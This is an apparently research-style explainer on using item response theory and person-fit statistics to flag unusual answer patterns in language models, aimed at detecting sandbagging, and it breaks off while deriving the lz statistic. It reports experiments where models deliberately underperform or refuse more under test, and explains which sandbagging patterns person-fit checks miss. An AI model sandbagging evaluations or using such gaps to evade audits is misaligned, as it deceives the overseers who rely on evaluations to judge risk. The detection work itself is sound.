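# Person-fit statistics for flagging aberrant answer patterns in AI models

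## What person-fit statistics test, and the item response model behind them

Person-fit statistics measure how well one test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers agrees with the known difficulty of the questions. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and traits with tests, developed them mostly from the 1970s on to find people whose exam scores misrepresented them because they had copied from a neighbour, guessed, or filled in the wrong row of the answer sheet. Researchers now apply the same statistics to large language models, with a benchmark as the exam and prompts as the questions, usually to check whether a model deliberately did worse than it could have.

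A person-fit statistic measures how far a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers strays from what its ability would predict. A total score leaves out this pattern. Suppose two models each pass 50 of the 100 items (single questions or prompts) on a benchmark. One passes the 50 items that most models pass and fails the rest, as expected if those were too hard for it. The other fails the 50 easy items and passes the 50 hard ones. Ability alone cannot account for the second model's answers, because a model that can do the hard items should be able to do the easy ones. Perhaps its training data contained the hard items, a scoring script misread its answers to the easy ones, or it failed them deliberately. A person-fit statistic cannot distinguish between these explanations.

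*Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (Felt, Castaneda and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person-fit statistic could find unusual answer patterns that scores miss. The data came from 394 patients in remission from Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, who had filled in a 12-item questionnaire on quality of life. Conventional outlier checks on the questionnaire's two subscale scores found nobody unusual, but the person-fit statistic flagged 18 patients with unremarkable scores and atypical combinations of answers. The cutoff was two standard deviations in either direction. If the statistic followed a normal curve, which the paper warns it typically does not, that cutoff would flag about 18 of any 394 people who answered ordinarily. The study is therefore good evidence that people with average scores can have unusual answer patterns, but much weaker evidence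 that anything was amiss with those 18 patients.

### The response matrix and the 2PL model

The method uses a response matrix, a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Each cell is 1 if the model passed the item and 0 if it failed, and each row is that model's response pattern. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) assembled such a matrix from up to 192 language models and 5,255 items in eight safety benchmarks. The criterion for passing differs between benchmarks. On benchmarks made up of harmful requests, a model generally passes an item by refusing. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign requests that look harmful, it passes by answering, and on TruthfulQA it passes by answering truthfully.

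Item response theory (IRT) is the family of statistical models that connects such a matrix to a trait nobody can observe directly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the two-parameter logistic (2PL) model, which gives the chance that a test-taker passes an item as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The ability θ (theta) belongs to the test-taker, and the other two quantities belong to the item. Difficulty b is the ability at which a test-taker passes half the time, and discrimination a is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty passes with probability 0.62 if a = 0.5, 0.73 if a = 1, and 0.88 if a = 2. If an item's discrimination is very low, every test-taker has close to a 50% chance of passing, so the result reveals little about ability.

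"Ability" here is a technical term for the level of whatever trait the items have in common. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, that trait is roughly a tendency to refuse, so a model with high "ability" tends to refuse more often than the others but may be no more capable.

If every item has the same discrimination, the 2PL model becomes the Rasch model. The total score then contains all the information in the answers about ability, which matters a good deal for person fit. Two AI models with the same score on the same items get the same θ, whichever items they passed. In the 2PL model, passing a more discriminating item counts for more, so two AI models with equal scores can get somewhat different values of θ.

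Real benchmarks fit the Rasch model rather poorly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within each of their eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected the model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. Adding a third parameter, for lucky guesses, improved the fit on only one benchmark, by one common criterion, and adding a fourth, for careless slips, improved it on none. That result may not carry over to multiple-choice benchmarks, because the study scored free-form responses, where luck presumably plays a small part. A model that picks at random among four options passes about a quarter of the items, however hard they are.

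### One dimension and local independence

A person-fit statistic relies on the assumptions of the item response model it is based on. Trabin and Weiss (1979), in *The Person Response Curve*, list three for models of this type: a specified curve shape (here logistic), unidimensionality and local independence.

Unidimensionality means that a single trait θ governs the answers to all the items. Safety benchmarks together don't meet this condition. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors behind the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, one factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Ability on HarmBench correlated negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, meaning that strict models tend to pass HarmBench items and fail OR-Bench-Hard items. On a scale that pooled both sets, a strict model would look erratic even though it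 consistently refuses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting a separate 2PL model to each benchmark.

Local independence means that, among test-takers of the same ability θ, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Answers are correlated across a whole population of models, because strong models pass most items and weak models pass few, but this correlation should vanish among models of exactly equal θ. The probability of a whole response pattern is then the product of the probabilities of the single answers, and this product is the basis for calling a pattern likely or unlikely. Two near-copies of the same prompt break the assumption. A model that fails one copy will nearly always fail the other, so multiplying their probabilities counts a single failure as two independent ones. Trabin and Weiss concede that nobody can demonstrate local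 independence directly, and they take evidence that a test measures one dimension as indirect support for it.

### A ten-item test

A small artificial test illustrates this. Its ten items follow the Rasch model with a = 1, and their difficulties run from −2.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.5. Three AI models take the test, and each passes five items.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
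| Difficulty b | −2.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| P(pass) at θ = 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Orderly model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models get the ability estimate θ = 0. Under the Rasch model, the estimate depends only on the number of items passed, and because the item difficulties are symmetric around 0, a model with θ = 0 passes five items on average.

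The orderly model passes the five easiest items and fails the five hardest. No other pattern is more probable at θ = 0, but a model of that ability produces it only about one time in twenty, because its chance of passing the items in the middle of the range is not far from one half. On average, a model at θ = 0 passes about 3.8 of the five easiest items. Some disorder is therefore normal, and the typical model, with four passes on those items and one stray pass on item 7, is closer to what the Rasch model predicts than the orderly model is.

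The odd model fails the three easiest items on the test and passes three items with difficulties above its estimated ability. Under local independence, the chance that a model at θ = 0 fails items 1, 2 and 3 is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.22, or about 0.003. A much weaker model could easily fail those three, but it would seldom also pass items 6, 7 and 8, so no single value of θ makes both parts of the pattern likely.

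### Origins in aptitude testing

The idea that a person's answers vary within one test is older than person-fit statistics. Trabin and Weiss trace it to two papers, from 1940 and 1942, in which Mosier estimated each person's ability and the spread around it. The ability estimates had a reliability of 0.88 (1 would be perfect), but the spread estimates had a reliability of only 0.55. Trabin and Weiss suspect that this low figure discouraged others from studying the subject for thirty years.

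It returned in the 1970s as a practical problem for the makers of aptitude tests. Levine and Rubin (1979), in *Measuring the Appropriateness of Multiple-Choice Test Scores*, asked whether a student's pattern of answers can show that the score is not an appropriate measure of that student's ability, and tested several indices on a simulation of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance exam. Psychometricians came to call such work appropriateness measurement. The aberrant examinees they had in mind included low-ability students who copy answers to hard questions from an abler neighbour, and very able students who misread easy questions because they are fluent in another language but not yet in English. Levine and Rubin also wanted to detect alignment errors (answers in the wrong rows), poor test-taking strategies and exceptional creativity. Drasgow, Levine and colleagues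 (1987), in *Modeling Incorrect Responses to Multiple-Choice Items with Multilinear Formula Score Theory*, included "deliberate failure", without further comment, in their own list of reasons why a score may be too low.

Such detection makes sense only if most people answer as the item response model predicts. Trabin and Weiss checked this with 151 college students' answers to 216 vocabulary items that varied widely in difficulty. They grouped the items by difficulty and compared each student's success rate at each level with the rate the model predicted. The predictions were good for over 90% of the students. Misfit did not correlate significantly with the students' motivation, test anxiety or sense of how hard the test was. Trabin and Weiss had expected this, since there was so little misfit to explain.

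A multiple-choice test can record which wrong option an examinee chose, as well as whether each answer was right. On a 30-item arithmetic test used by the US armed forces, Drasgow and colleagues found that the best methods using the choice of wrong option caught some kinds of aberrant answering more than twice as often as any method using only right and wrong. An auditor of language models often has less evidence, because free-form responses that a judge marks only as pass or fail have no wrong options to compare.

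### Sandbagging, and why evaluators want a test of answers alone

AI evaluators are most interested in deliberate failure, which was an afterthought in the older literature. They call it sandbagging, which means deliberately misrepresenting what one can or would do on an evaluation, usually by underperforming. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with formalising the notion for evaluations of AI capabilities, and adds that it predates AI safety. Developers and regulators rely on evaluations to judge how dangerous a model is, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns of models that "play dumb" under audit and show dangerous capabilities once in use.

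Experimenters can prompt models to sandbag. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any question) told a model to answer wrongly wherever a correct answer might give dangerous information. The model gave wrong answers to questions it answered correctly under control instructions. In another experiment, the prompt gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and added that a score above 50% would rule out its deployment. The model performed worse, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. A model that answers wrongly because it was told to is obedient more than devious, and neither experiment shows how often models would sandbag without such prompts.

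A model can make itself look better than it is, as well as underperform. On a benchmark of harmful requests, it can do this by refusing more under test than it would in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to do this on HarmBench.

Most other ways of finding sandbagging need more than a model's answers. Chain-of-thought monitoring requires access to the model's reasoning. Probes are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, so they require access to those. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* notes that probes also behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception. Other researchers recover withheld capabilities by further training, which an outsider usually cannot do to a proprietary model. An outside auditor often has only an interface that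 takes prompts and returns text. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues designed their person-fit audit for an auditor in that position, who can use published item parameters and query the suspect model but has no earlier, honest run of it for comparison.

Because person-fit statistics use only a model's answers, they can miss deliberate failure. In the ten-item test, a strong model that could pass every item but deliberately fails items 6 to 10 produces exactly the same pattern as the orderly model, so its answers don't distinguish it from an honest model at θ = 0. Person-fit statistics detect inconsistency between answers and difficulty. A model that fails items for a reason unrelated to difficulty, for instance only those on one topic, is more likely to produce a pattern like that of the odd model.

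### The four steps

An audit by person fit goes through four steps:

1. Calibrate the items. The auditor, or whoever publishes the item parameters, estimates the difficulty and discrimination of each item from the answers of many reference models.
2. Estimate the ability of the model under suspicion from its own answers, with the item parameters held constant.
3. Compute a person-fit statistic. The most common one, lz, is a standardised log-likelihood of the response pattern; simpler indices count Guttman errors, pairs of items in which the model fails the easier and passes the harder.
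4. Compare the result with a threshold, which the auditor sets so that only a tolerable share of ordinary models falls on the wrong side of it. A model on the wrong side gets a flag, and a person then has to find out why.

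## Estimating item difficulties from a population of reference models

Nobody knows the difficulty of a benchmark item in advance, so a calibrator has to estimate it, and the later steps of an audit treat the estimate as exact. Errors in these estimates can make an ordinary model look odd. Suppose an item's true discrimination is 1 and the calibrator estimates it at 4. A model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty fails the item about 27% of the time, but its chance of failing would be below 2% if the estimate were right, so the audit treats an ordinary failure as very unusual.

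### From a response matrix to item parameters

The first step in calibration is to collect responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave their items to chat models with between one billion and about a trillion parameters through OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models behind one interface. They took one response from each model to each item at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, and scored it with the judge prescribed by the item's benchmark. They discarded responses for which the judge returned no valid score.

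A model under audit has to answer under the same conditions as the reference models, or its estimated ability may be too high or too low. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared ability estimates for 22 models that appear on two leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The estimates from one leaderboard tended to be higher than those from the other. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring, since one leaderboard recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option and the other recorded only whether its answer was correct. The leaderboards also used different prompts.

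The calibrator then removes items that every reference model passes or every reference model fails, because they have no finite difficulty estimate. If all the models pass an item, for example, the fit keeps improving as b falls towards minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues started with 5,255 items and kept 5,067 after removing these and the unanswered ones. If a suspect model fails an item that every reference model passes, that failure is very unusual, but the person-fit statistic no longer includes it. An auditor could keep a separate list of such items and read the failures by hand.

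Some researchers screen items more strictly. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MEDIRT, a framework for testing medical knowledge with 1,100 exam questions in 11 topics. Within each topic, the team kept only the questions whose answers were related strongly enough to a single underlying factor, which left 645 of the 1,100.

The usual way to estimate the item parameters is marginal maximum likelihood. For a given θ, the probability of a model's response pattern is the product of its single-answer probabilities. Since θ is unknown, the calibrator averages this product over an assumed distribution of abilities:

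L(x) = ∫ φ(θ) · ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ · (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xⱼ) dθ

Here xⱼ is the model's score on item j, Pⱼ(θ) is the chance of passing that item, and φ is the density of the ability distribution. By convention φ is the standard normal curve, which is also the default in widely used software, according to *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026). The calibrator chooses a and b to maximize the product of L over all reference models.

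An algorithm that Bock and Aitkin published in 1981 estimates the item parameters in two alternating steps. It starts from rough parameters and calculates, for each model, the probability of each ability level on a grid, given that model's answers. It then uses these probabilities to calculate the expected number of passes and failures on each item at each level, and fits a new curve for each item to those counts. The new curves change the ability probabilities, so the two steps repeat until the parameters converge.

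An alternative is to estimate every model's θ jointly with the item parameters. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, reject this because each additional model adds another unknown θ, so the item estimates are not guaranteed to converge on the true values, however many models take the test. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) does use joint estimation, with Gaussian priors to stabilise it. The objection probably matters less for long benchmarks than for short exams, because hundreds of items are enough to estimate each θ fairly well.

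The answers alone do not determine the scale. Adding 5 to every θ and every b, or doubling them all and halving every a, leaves each product a(θ − b) and every predicted probability unchanged. Assuming that abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 fixes the scale but makes it depend on the cohort. A difficulty of 1 then means one standard deviation above the average reference model, and the same item would get a lower value in a stronger cohort. Shifting or stretching the scale does not affect person fit, but assuming the wrong shape for the ability distribution may, because the assumed shape can affect both item parameters and abilities. For example, a normal curve does not fit a cohort with a strict cluster and a permissive cluster.

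With the item parameters in hand, the auditor holds them constant and estimates the ability of a new model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use the posterior mode, which is the most probable θ given the answers and a standard normal prior. Under the 2PL model it solves

Σⱼ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = θ.

The left side is how many more items the model passes than θ predicts, with each item weighted by its discrimination. The right side comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0. Without the prior, the estimate would be infinite for a model that passes every item. A model that passes all ten items of the artificial test in the previous section instead gets a θ of about 2.

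Luo and colleagues tested whether item parameters hold for models that weren't used to estimate them. They estimated the parameters from 57 of their 71 models, then estimated each remaining model's ability from its answers to 80% of the items and predicted its answers to the other 20%. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time, which supports reusing item parameters for new models, at least those much like the models in the cohort.

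### Why discriminations and difficulties diverge

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, while benchmarks have many items and few models. OR-Bench-Hard, the largest of the eight safety benchmarks, has 1,318 usable items, so a 2PL fit must estimate 2,636 item parameters from fewer than 200 response patterns.

An item's estimated discrimination, a, can grow without limit when all models above a certain ability pass the item and all models below it fail. A steeper curve always fits this pattern better, so the estimate increases until the software reaches its iteration limit. The pattern can occur by chance. If exactly one of 170 models fails an item unrelated to ability, that model is the weakest in the cohort with probability 1/170. Among 500 such items, about three would look like perfect discriminators.

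An item's estimated difficulty can diverge even when some models pass the item and others fail it. Software usually estimates an intercept k = −ab and then calculates the difficulty as b = −k/a. If 90% of models of average ability pass an item, k is about 2.2. The difficulty is then −2.2 with a = 1 but −11 with a = 0.2, so when discrimination is low, a small error in it changes the difficulty a lot. Takayama and Shimizu found the extreme case in MMLU's high-school mathematics, where 121 of 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. They used the median to summarise the difficulties of the rest, because one poorly estimated item can dominate a mean.

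Priors fix much of this. A prior specifies which parameter values are plausible before the answers are seen, and an estimate moves far from those values only if the answers strongly support it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept. The log-normal prior penalizes very large discriminations and rules out negative ones, so an item that stronger models fail more often, perhaps because of a wrong label, gets a discrimination near zero.

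They tested the priors by splitting the cohort randomly in half and fitting the 2PL model to each half separately. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Over ten random splits without priors, an average of 28% remained on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench, so most of the apparent discrimination of these items was noise. With priors, the figures rose to 68% and 76%, and most estimates hardly changed.

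These numbers show that the priors remove inflated values, which is what a person-fit audit most needs. They are weaker evidence that the calibrator has found the truly discriminating items, because a prior so tight that it gave every item the same discrimination would score 100% on this measure.

Rank correlations directly test whether items keep the same order of discrimination. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) split 102 models into halves of 51 and fitted each half with priors. The discriminations from the two halves had an average rank correlation of 0.61, which seems moderate for this purpose, though the paper calls it strong. It implies a reliability of about 0.76 for all 102 models by the Spearman-Brown formula, which converts a half-sample correlation into a full-sample one. Each half also correlated at 0.87 with the full cohort, but that figure is inflated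 because the full cohort includes the models in each half.

### Choosing between one and four parameters

Psychometricians also call the Rasch model the one-parameter or 1PL model. The guessing parameter of the 3PL model is a floor c under the chance of passing, and the slip parameter of the 4PL model is a ceiling d over it:

P(pass) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With c = 0 and d = 1, this is the 2PL model. Extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to the calibration data, so a fair comparison has to penalise them. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 5.1 points for 170 models. Lower values are better on both. The table gives the results of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues as differences from the 2PL model, so a negative number means the alternative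 model did better.

| Benchmark | Items | 1PL, AIC | 1PL, BIC | 3PL, AIC | 3PL, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | +1,005 | −632 | +1,132 | +2,772 |
| HarmBench | 296 | +615 | −304 | −60 | +863 |
| SORRY-Bench | 438 | +1,088 | −280 | +450 | +1,821 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 802 | +903 | −1,560 | +1,066 | +3,532 |
| AHB | 676 | +578 | −1,539 | +603 | +2,723 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,318 | +787 | −3,319 | +2,880 | +6,990 |
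| Health-ORSC | 200 | +748 | +125 | +183 | +809 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +460 | −2,089 | +1,554 | +4,106 |

The 2PL model has the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the 1PL model has the better BIC on seven. On OR-Bench-Hard, giving each item its own discrimination adds about 1,300 parameters and improves the fit by about 3,400 points. That is more than the AIC penalty of about 2,600 points for those parameters, but less than the BIC penalty of about 6,700.

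Fonseca Rivera and colleagues follow AIC and choose the 2PL model, because the 1PL model would ignore the wide spread in discriminations. The choice is reasonable, but the BIC result suggests that 170 models are barely enough to estimate a separate discrimination for every item. Their priors are a compromise, because pulling the discriminations together brings the 2PL fit closer to the 1PL model.

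AIC favours the 3PL model only on HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suspect that a lenient judge passes some responses whatever the AI model does, which would look like a guessing floor. AIC never favours the 4PL model, which fits worse than the 3PL on several benchmarks. Because the 3PL is a special case of the 4PL, the 4PL can only fit worse if the optimisation failed to find the best fit.

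Other researchers have nevertheless fitted the 4PL model to smaller cohorts. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) used it with 114 models on seven preference and multiple-choice benchmarks to find items with wrong reference answers. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used only 12 models for 41,871 items. Its method, PSN-IRT, trains one neural network to turn a model's identity into an ability and another to turn an item's identity into the four item parameters. PSN-IRT predicted held-out answers correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for a 4PL model fitted by maximum likelihood.

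Item parameters can predict answers well and still be untrustworthy. Twelve models' pass-or-fail answers to an item can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average at least ten of the 41,871 items share each pattern, and the answers cannot distinguish those items. When Zhou and colleagues retrained on random subsets of the items, the parameters correlated at 0.74 to 0.95 with the full-data estimates. But they did not vary the models, and with only 12, the choice of models is the greater source of error.

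In a person-fit audit of a multiple-choice benchmark, fixing the floor at the chance rate (0.25 for four options) may be safer than estimating it for each item. For free-form responses, the 2PL model with priors looks like the best default at current cohort sizes.

### How many reference models are enough

The first large calibrations drew on public records of many models. According to Takayama and Shimizu, metabench (Kipnis and colleagues, 2025) used more than 5,000 model records. Both metabench and tinyBenchmarks (2024) cut benchmarks to between 1% and 3% of their items to make evaluation cheaper. Fluid Benchmarking (2025) chose items adaptively for each model for the same reason. All three can supply calibrated items to an auditor, but the records behind them go out of date. Luo and colleagues criticise tinyBenchmarks for relying on outdated archival data, and they collected new responses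 from their 71 models instead.

| Source | Models | Items | Item response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (PSN-IRT) | 12 | 41,871 | 4PL |
| Luo and colleagues (MEDIRT) | 71 | 645 of 1,100 kept | 2PL, one per topic |
| Land and Bikel | 114 | seven benchmarks | 4PL |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | up to 192 | 5,067 of 5,255 kept | 2PL, one per benchmark |
| Paquin and Jain | 1,000 | 14,042 | 2PL |
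| metabench | over 5,000 records | six benchmarks | several |
| Takayama and Shimizu | 6,544 entries | 14,042 | 2PL, one per subject |

Takayama and Shimizu simulated how the error in estimated item parameters changes as the number of models grows from 25 to 1,000. From 100 models upwards, the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models, and collecting responses from 680 models instead of 170 would be a lot of work.

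The error in an estimated difficulty depends on the item. If all abilities were known and every discrimination were 1, 170 models would give a standard error of about 0.17 for the difficulty of an item that half of them pass. For an item that 95% of them pass, the standard error would be about 0.4, because nearly all the information comes from the eight or nine models that fail. With 71 models, the standard errors would be about 0.26 and 0.6. This is a problem for person-fit statistics because failures on very easy items affect them most.

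Difficulties are easier to estimate than discriminations. Paquin and Jain calibrated MMLU separately on two random halves of 500 models each, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* reported a correlation of only 0.61 for discriminations, but each half had about a tenth as many models. Someone with few reference models might therefore do better with a method that needs only the order of difficulties.

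A calibrator can also get more information from a model by using the probability it gives to the correct option, which some models report, instead of a pass or fail. In the simulations, adding 50 models with such probabilities to 100 pass-or-fail models reduced the item error slightly more than adding another 100 pass-or-fail models. This gain depends on both kinds of record measuring the same thing, and the differences between the two MMLU leaderboards suggest that real records may not. It is also unavailable for free-form responses that a judge only passes or fails. Asking one model the same question many times reduces the noise in that model's score but doesn't increase the number of test-takers.

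Predicting difficulty from an item's text would remove the need for reference models, but so far it works poorly. Paquin and Jain fed MMLU questions and their answer options to a small, frozen pretrained text encoder and used its output to predict difficulty. The predictions explained about 13% of the variance in difficulty on unseen items. An item's subject alone explained slightly more, and the two together explained 16%. A stronger predictor might do better, and results from one encoder can't establish Paquin and Jain's conclusion that no method can recover most of the difficulty from the text. For now, an auditor needs reference models' answers to a new item before using it.

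### Related models are not independent test-takers

The calculations above treat every model as a separate test-taker, but many of the models are closely related. Paquin and Jain report that their 1,000 leaderboard models contain 869 distinct checkpoints (saved sets of model weights) and only 50 combinations of base family and size. In the cohort of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 36 of the 192 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Several models from other developers, including Nous Research, NVIDIA and DeepSeek, have the name of Meta's Llama in their names. When the researchers queried 16 models again, two catalogue entries appeared to serve the same weights.

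Relatives tend to share mistakes. If two fine-tunes of one base model fail the same item for the same inherited reason, the second failure adds little evidence about the item's difficulty. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a feel for the loss. When N models fall into families of m members each, and answers to an item correlate at ρ within a family after allowing for ability, the effective sample size is

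N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 models in 50 families of 20, a within-family correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective sample to about 345, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 95. Real families differ in size, and these figures are not estimates for MMLU, but even a modest correlation removes most of the advantage of a large leaderboard.

Takayama and Shimizu found signs of such family patterns. When they plotted ability on one MMLU subject against the average probability of a correct answer, the models fell into separate bands, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. Models in different bands could have the same average but different abilities, which suggests that the Mistral family does well on a different mix of items. If one family dominates the cohort, that family's mix will look normal.

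Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for item parameters when there are a thousand models. Their correlation of 0.992 between random halves does not establish this, because every large family has members in both halves, so the two sets of estimates share the same biases. A cohort with different families might give different difficulties.

A better check is to leave out whole families. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did something close to this with 122 models from 17 developers on 1,000 items of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. It removed one developer's models at a time and recalculated each item's difficulty. The new difficulties correlated with the originals at 0.999 on average, and above 0.988 when any one of the five largest developers was removed. This is reassuring, but the difficulties were simple statistics from the score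 table rather than 2PL estimates, and the two sets of difficulties in each comparison share all the models that remained. According to the paper, the result does not establish that models are independent.

To account for dependence among the reference models, a calibrator can start by removing duplicate checkpoints, which is easy and has no drawback. The calibrator can then keep one model per family and size, or keep them all and give each family the same total weight. Error estimates should come from resampling whole families instead of single models. Before an audit, it also makes sense to recalibrate without the suspect model's relatives and see whether the suspect's person-fit statistic changes much.

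### Reference models that sandbag or have seen the answers

Calibration usually relies on the assumption that the reference models tried to answer correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues make this assumption about their cohort. The same cohort is often used to set the flagging threshold too. If some of the reference models sandbag, their failures become part of the baseline for normal answers.

A few sandbagging models in the reference population can substantially change the estimates for a single item. Suppose 95% of 170 models pass an item with a discrimination of 1, which puts its difficulty at about −3.4. If ten of the models that passed now fail it on purpose, the pass rate drops to about 89% and the estimated difficulty rises to about −2.5. The estimated chance that a model of average ability fails the item rises from 3% to 8%, so another sandbagging model that fails it looks less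 unusual than it should. If the ten are among the strongest models, the estimated discrimination also falls, and the failure counts for even less as evidence of sandbagging.

Contamination, where a model's training data contained the benchmark's answers, lowers the estimated difficulties because contaminated models pass items that are too hard for them. A weak model's pass on those items then looks less unusual. If the contaminated models are mostly weak ones, the estimated discriminations fall too. Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing floors on many items as a warning of contamination, though the multiple-choice format and the small cohort could also explain them.

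One remedy is to remove aberrant models from the cohort in rounds. The calibrator fits the items, computes a person-fit statistic for every reference model, sets aside the worst-fitting models, and repeats the process until the item parameters stop changing. This works if aberrant models are a minority and differ from one another. However, a model that isn't sandbagging but had unusual training can fit as poorly as one that is, and removing all such models narrows the range of behaviour treated as normal. The calibrator should therefore report the parameters with and without the excluded models.

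Another option is to calibrate on models that have little reason or capacity to sandbag, such as small or older ones. To limit contamination, evaluators can use items written after the reference models' training data ended. Neither cleaning nor statistics will help if most strong models underperform on the same items. The calibration would record those items as hard, and a person-fit statistic would miss the underperformance because it only measures departures from the calibration.

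### Models stronger than the whole cohort

A new frontier model can have a higher ability than any reference model. Zhou and colleagues found that even the hardest items in their 11 benchmarks rarely had a difficulty above 1, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had estimated abilities well above 3. These estimates come from 12 models, but benchmark saturation is a familiar problem.

HarmBench's scale runs from permissive to strict, so a very capable model may well sit in the middle. The problem arises there for a model that refuses more than any reference model. The cohort of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also has gaps at the top of the capability range, since its only GPT-5 models are mini and nano versions.

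Saturated items give little information about either ability or fit. The information that one item gives about θ is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the chance of passing is one half. With 200 items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.14 for a model at θ = 0 and about 0.53 for a model at θ = 4, which passes 98% of the items. The standard normal prior also pulls the estimate towards the cohort's average, so a strong model's ability is underestimated. This distorts the fit, because the model's passes on hard items then look more surprising than they are.

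The 2PL gives such a model, at θ = 4, about a 0.25% chance of failing an item with a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1. If the model misreads one question in a hundred, or a judge misscores one response in a hundred, most of its failures on such items have nothing to do with ability, yet each is highly improbable under the 2PL. The 4PL accounts for such errors with a ceiling on the probability of a correct answer, but calibrators cannot estimate this ceiling reliably from cohorts of 170. They could instead set one ceiling for all items, based on the judge's error rate.

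The lasting solution is to add harder items and stronger reference models. Recalibrating on a new cohort changes the scale, so the calibrator has to link the new parameters to the old ones using items that appear in both calibrations. Only the origin and unit of the scale can differ, so a shift and a rescaling should align the two sets of difficulties for these items. If an item's two difficulties still differ after linking, its difficulty relative to the other items has changed, perhaps because its answer has leaked into training data, and it should not be used for linking.

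Until such a recalibration exists, an auditor can at least check how much information the items give at the suspect model's estimated ability. If nearly all the items are saturated there, the auditor should report that the benchmark cannot test the model's fit, because a normal-looking result would be very weak evidence that the answer pattern is normal.

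## The lz statistic and how it is computed

With calibrated items and an estimate of a model's ability, an auditor can calculate the probability of the model's whole response pattern by multiplying P for each pass and 1 − P for each failure. Over hundreds of items the product is tiny, so it is easier to work with its natural logarithm, which is a sum:

l = Σⱼ [xⱼ log Pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) log(1 − Pⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is the model's score on item j, and Pⱼ is the chance that a model with the estimated ability passes that item. This log-likelihood is never positive and is lower for less probable answer patterns. Levine and Rubin used it as an index of aberrant answering in 1979.

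### Why the log-likelihood needs standardising

Whether a given log-likelihood is unusually low depends on the test-taker's ability. In *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*, Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984) calculated the log-likelihood, l, for 464 students who had taken the 85 verbal items of the Scholastic Aptitude Test. The average l was about −36 among the weakest students, −42 among students with an ability near −1, and −30 among the strongest. A value of −42 was therefore ordinary for a student somewhat below average but quite low for a strong one.

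The differences arise because some answers are harder to predict than others. An item that a model has a 50% chance of passing contributes −0.69 to l whether the model passes or fails. An item that it has a 99% chance of passing contributes only −0.06 on average. On a benchmark of 200 items, an ordinary model would have an l of about −139 if its chance on every item were 50%, and about −11 if its chance were 99%. Missing answers cause a similar problem, because a model with fewer scored responses has fewer negative terms in its sum. Drasgow and his co-authors had this problem in mind too, since students who skip different questions are in effect taking different tests.

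Their remedy was to subtract the value of l that the item response model predicts at the estimated ability, and to divide by the predicted standard deviation:

lz = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

The expected value and the variance follow from the item probabilities:

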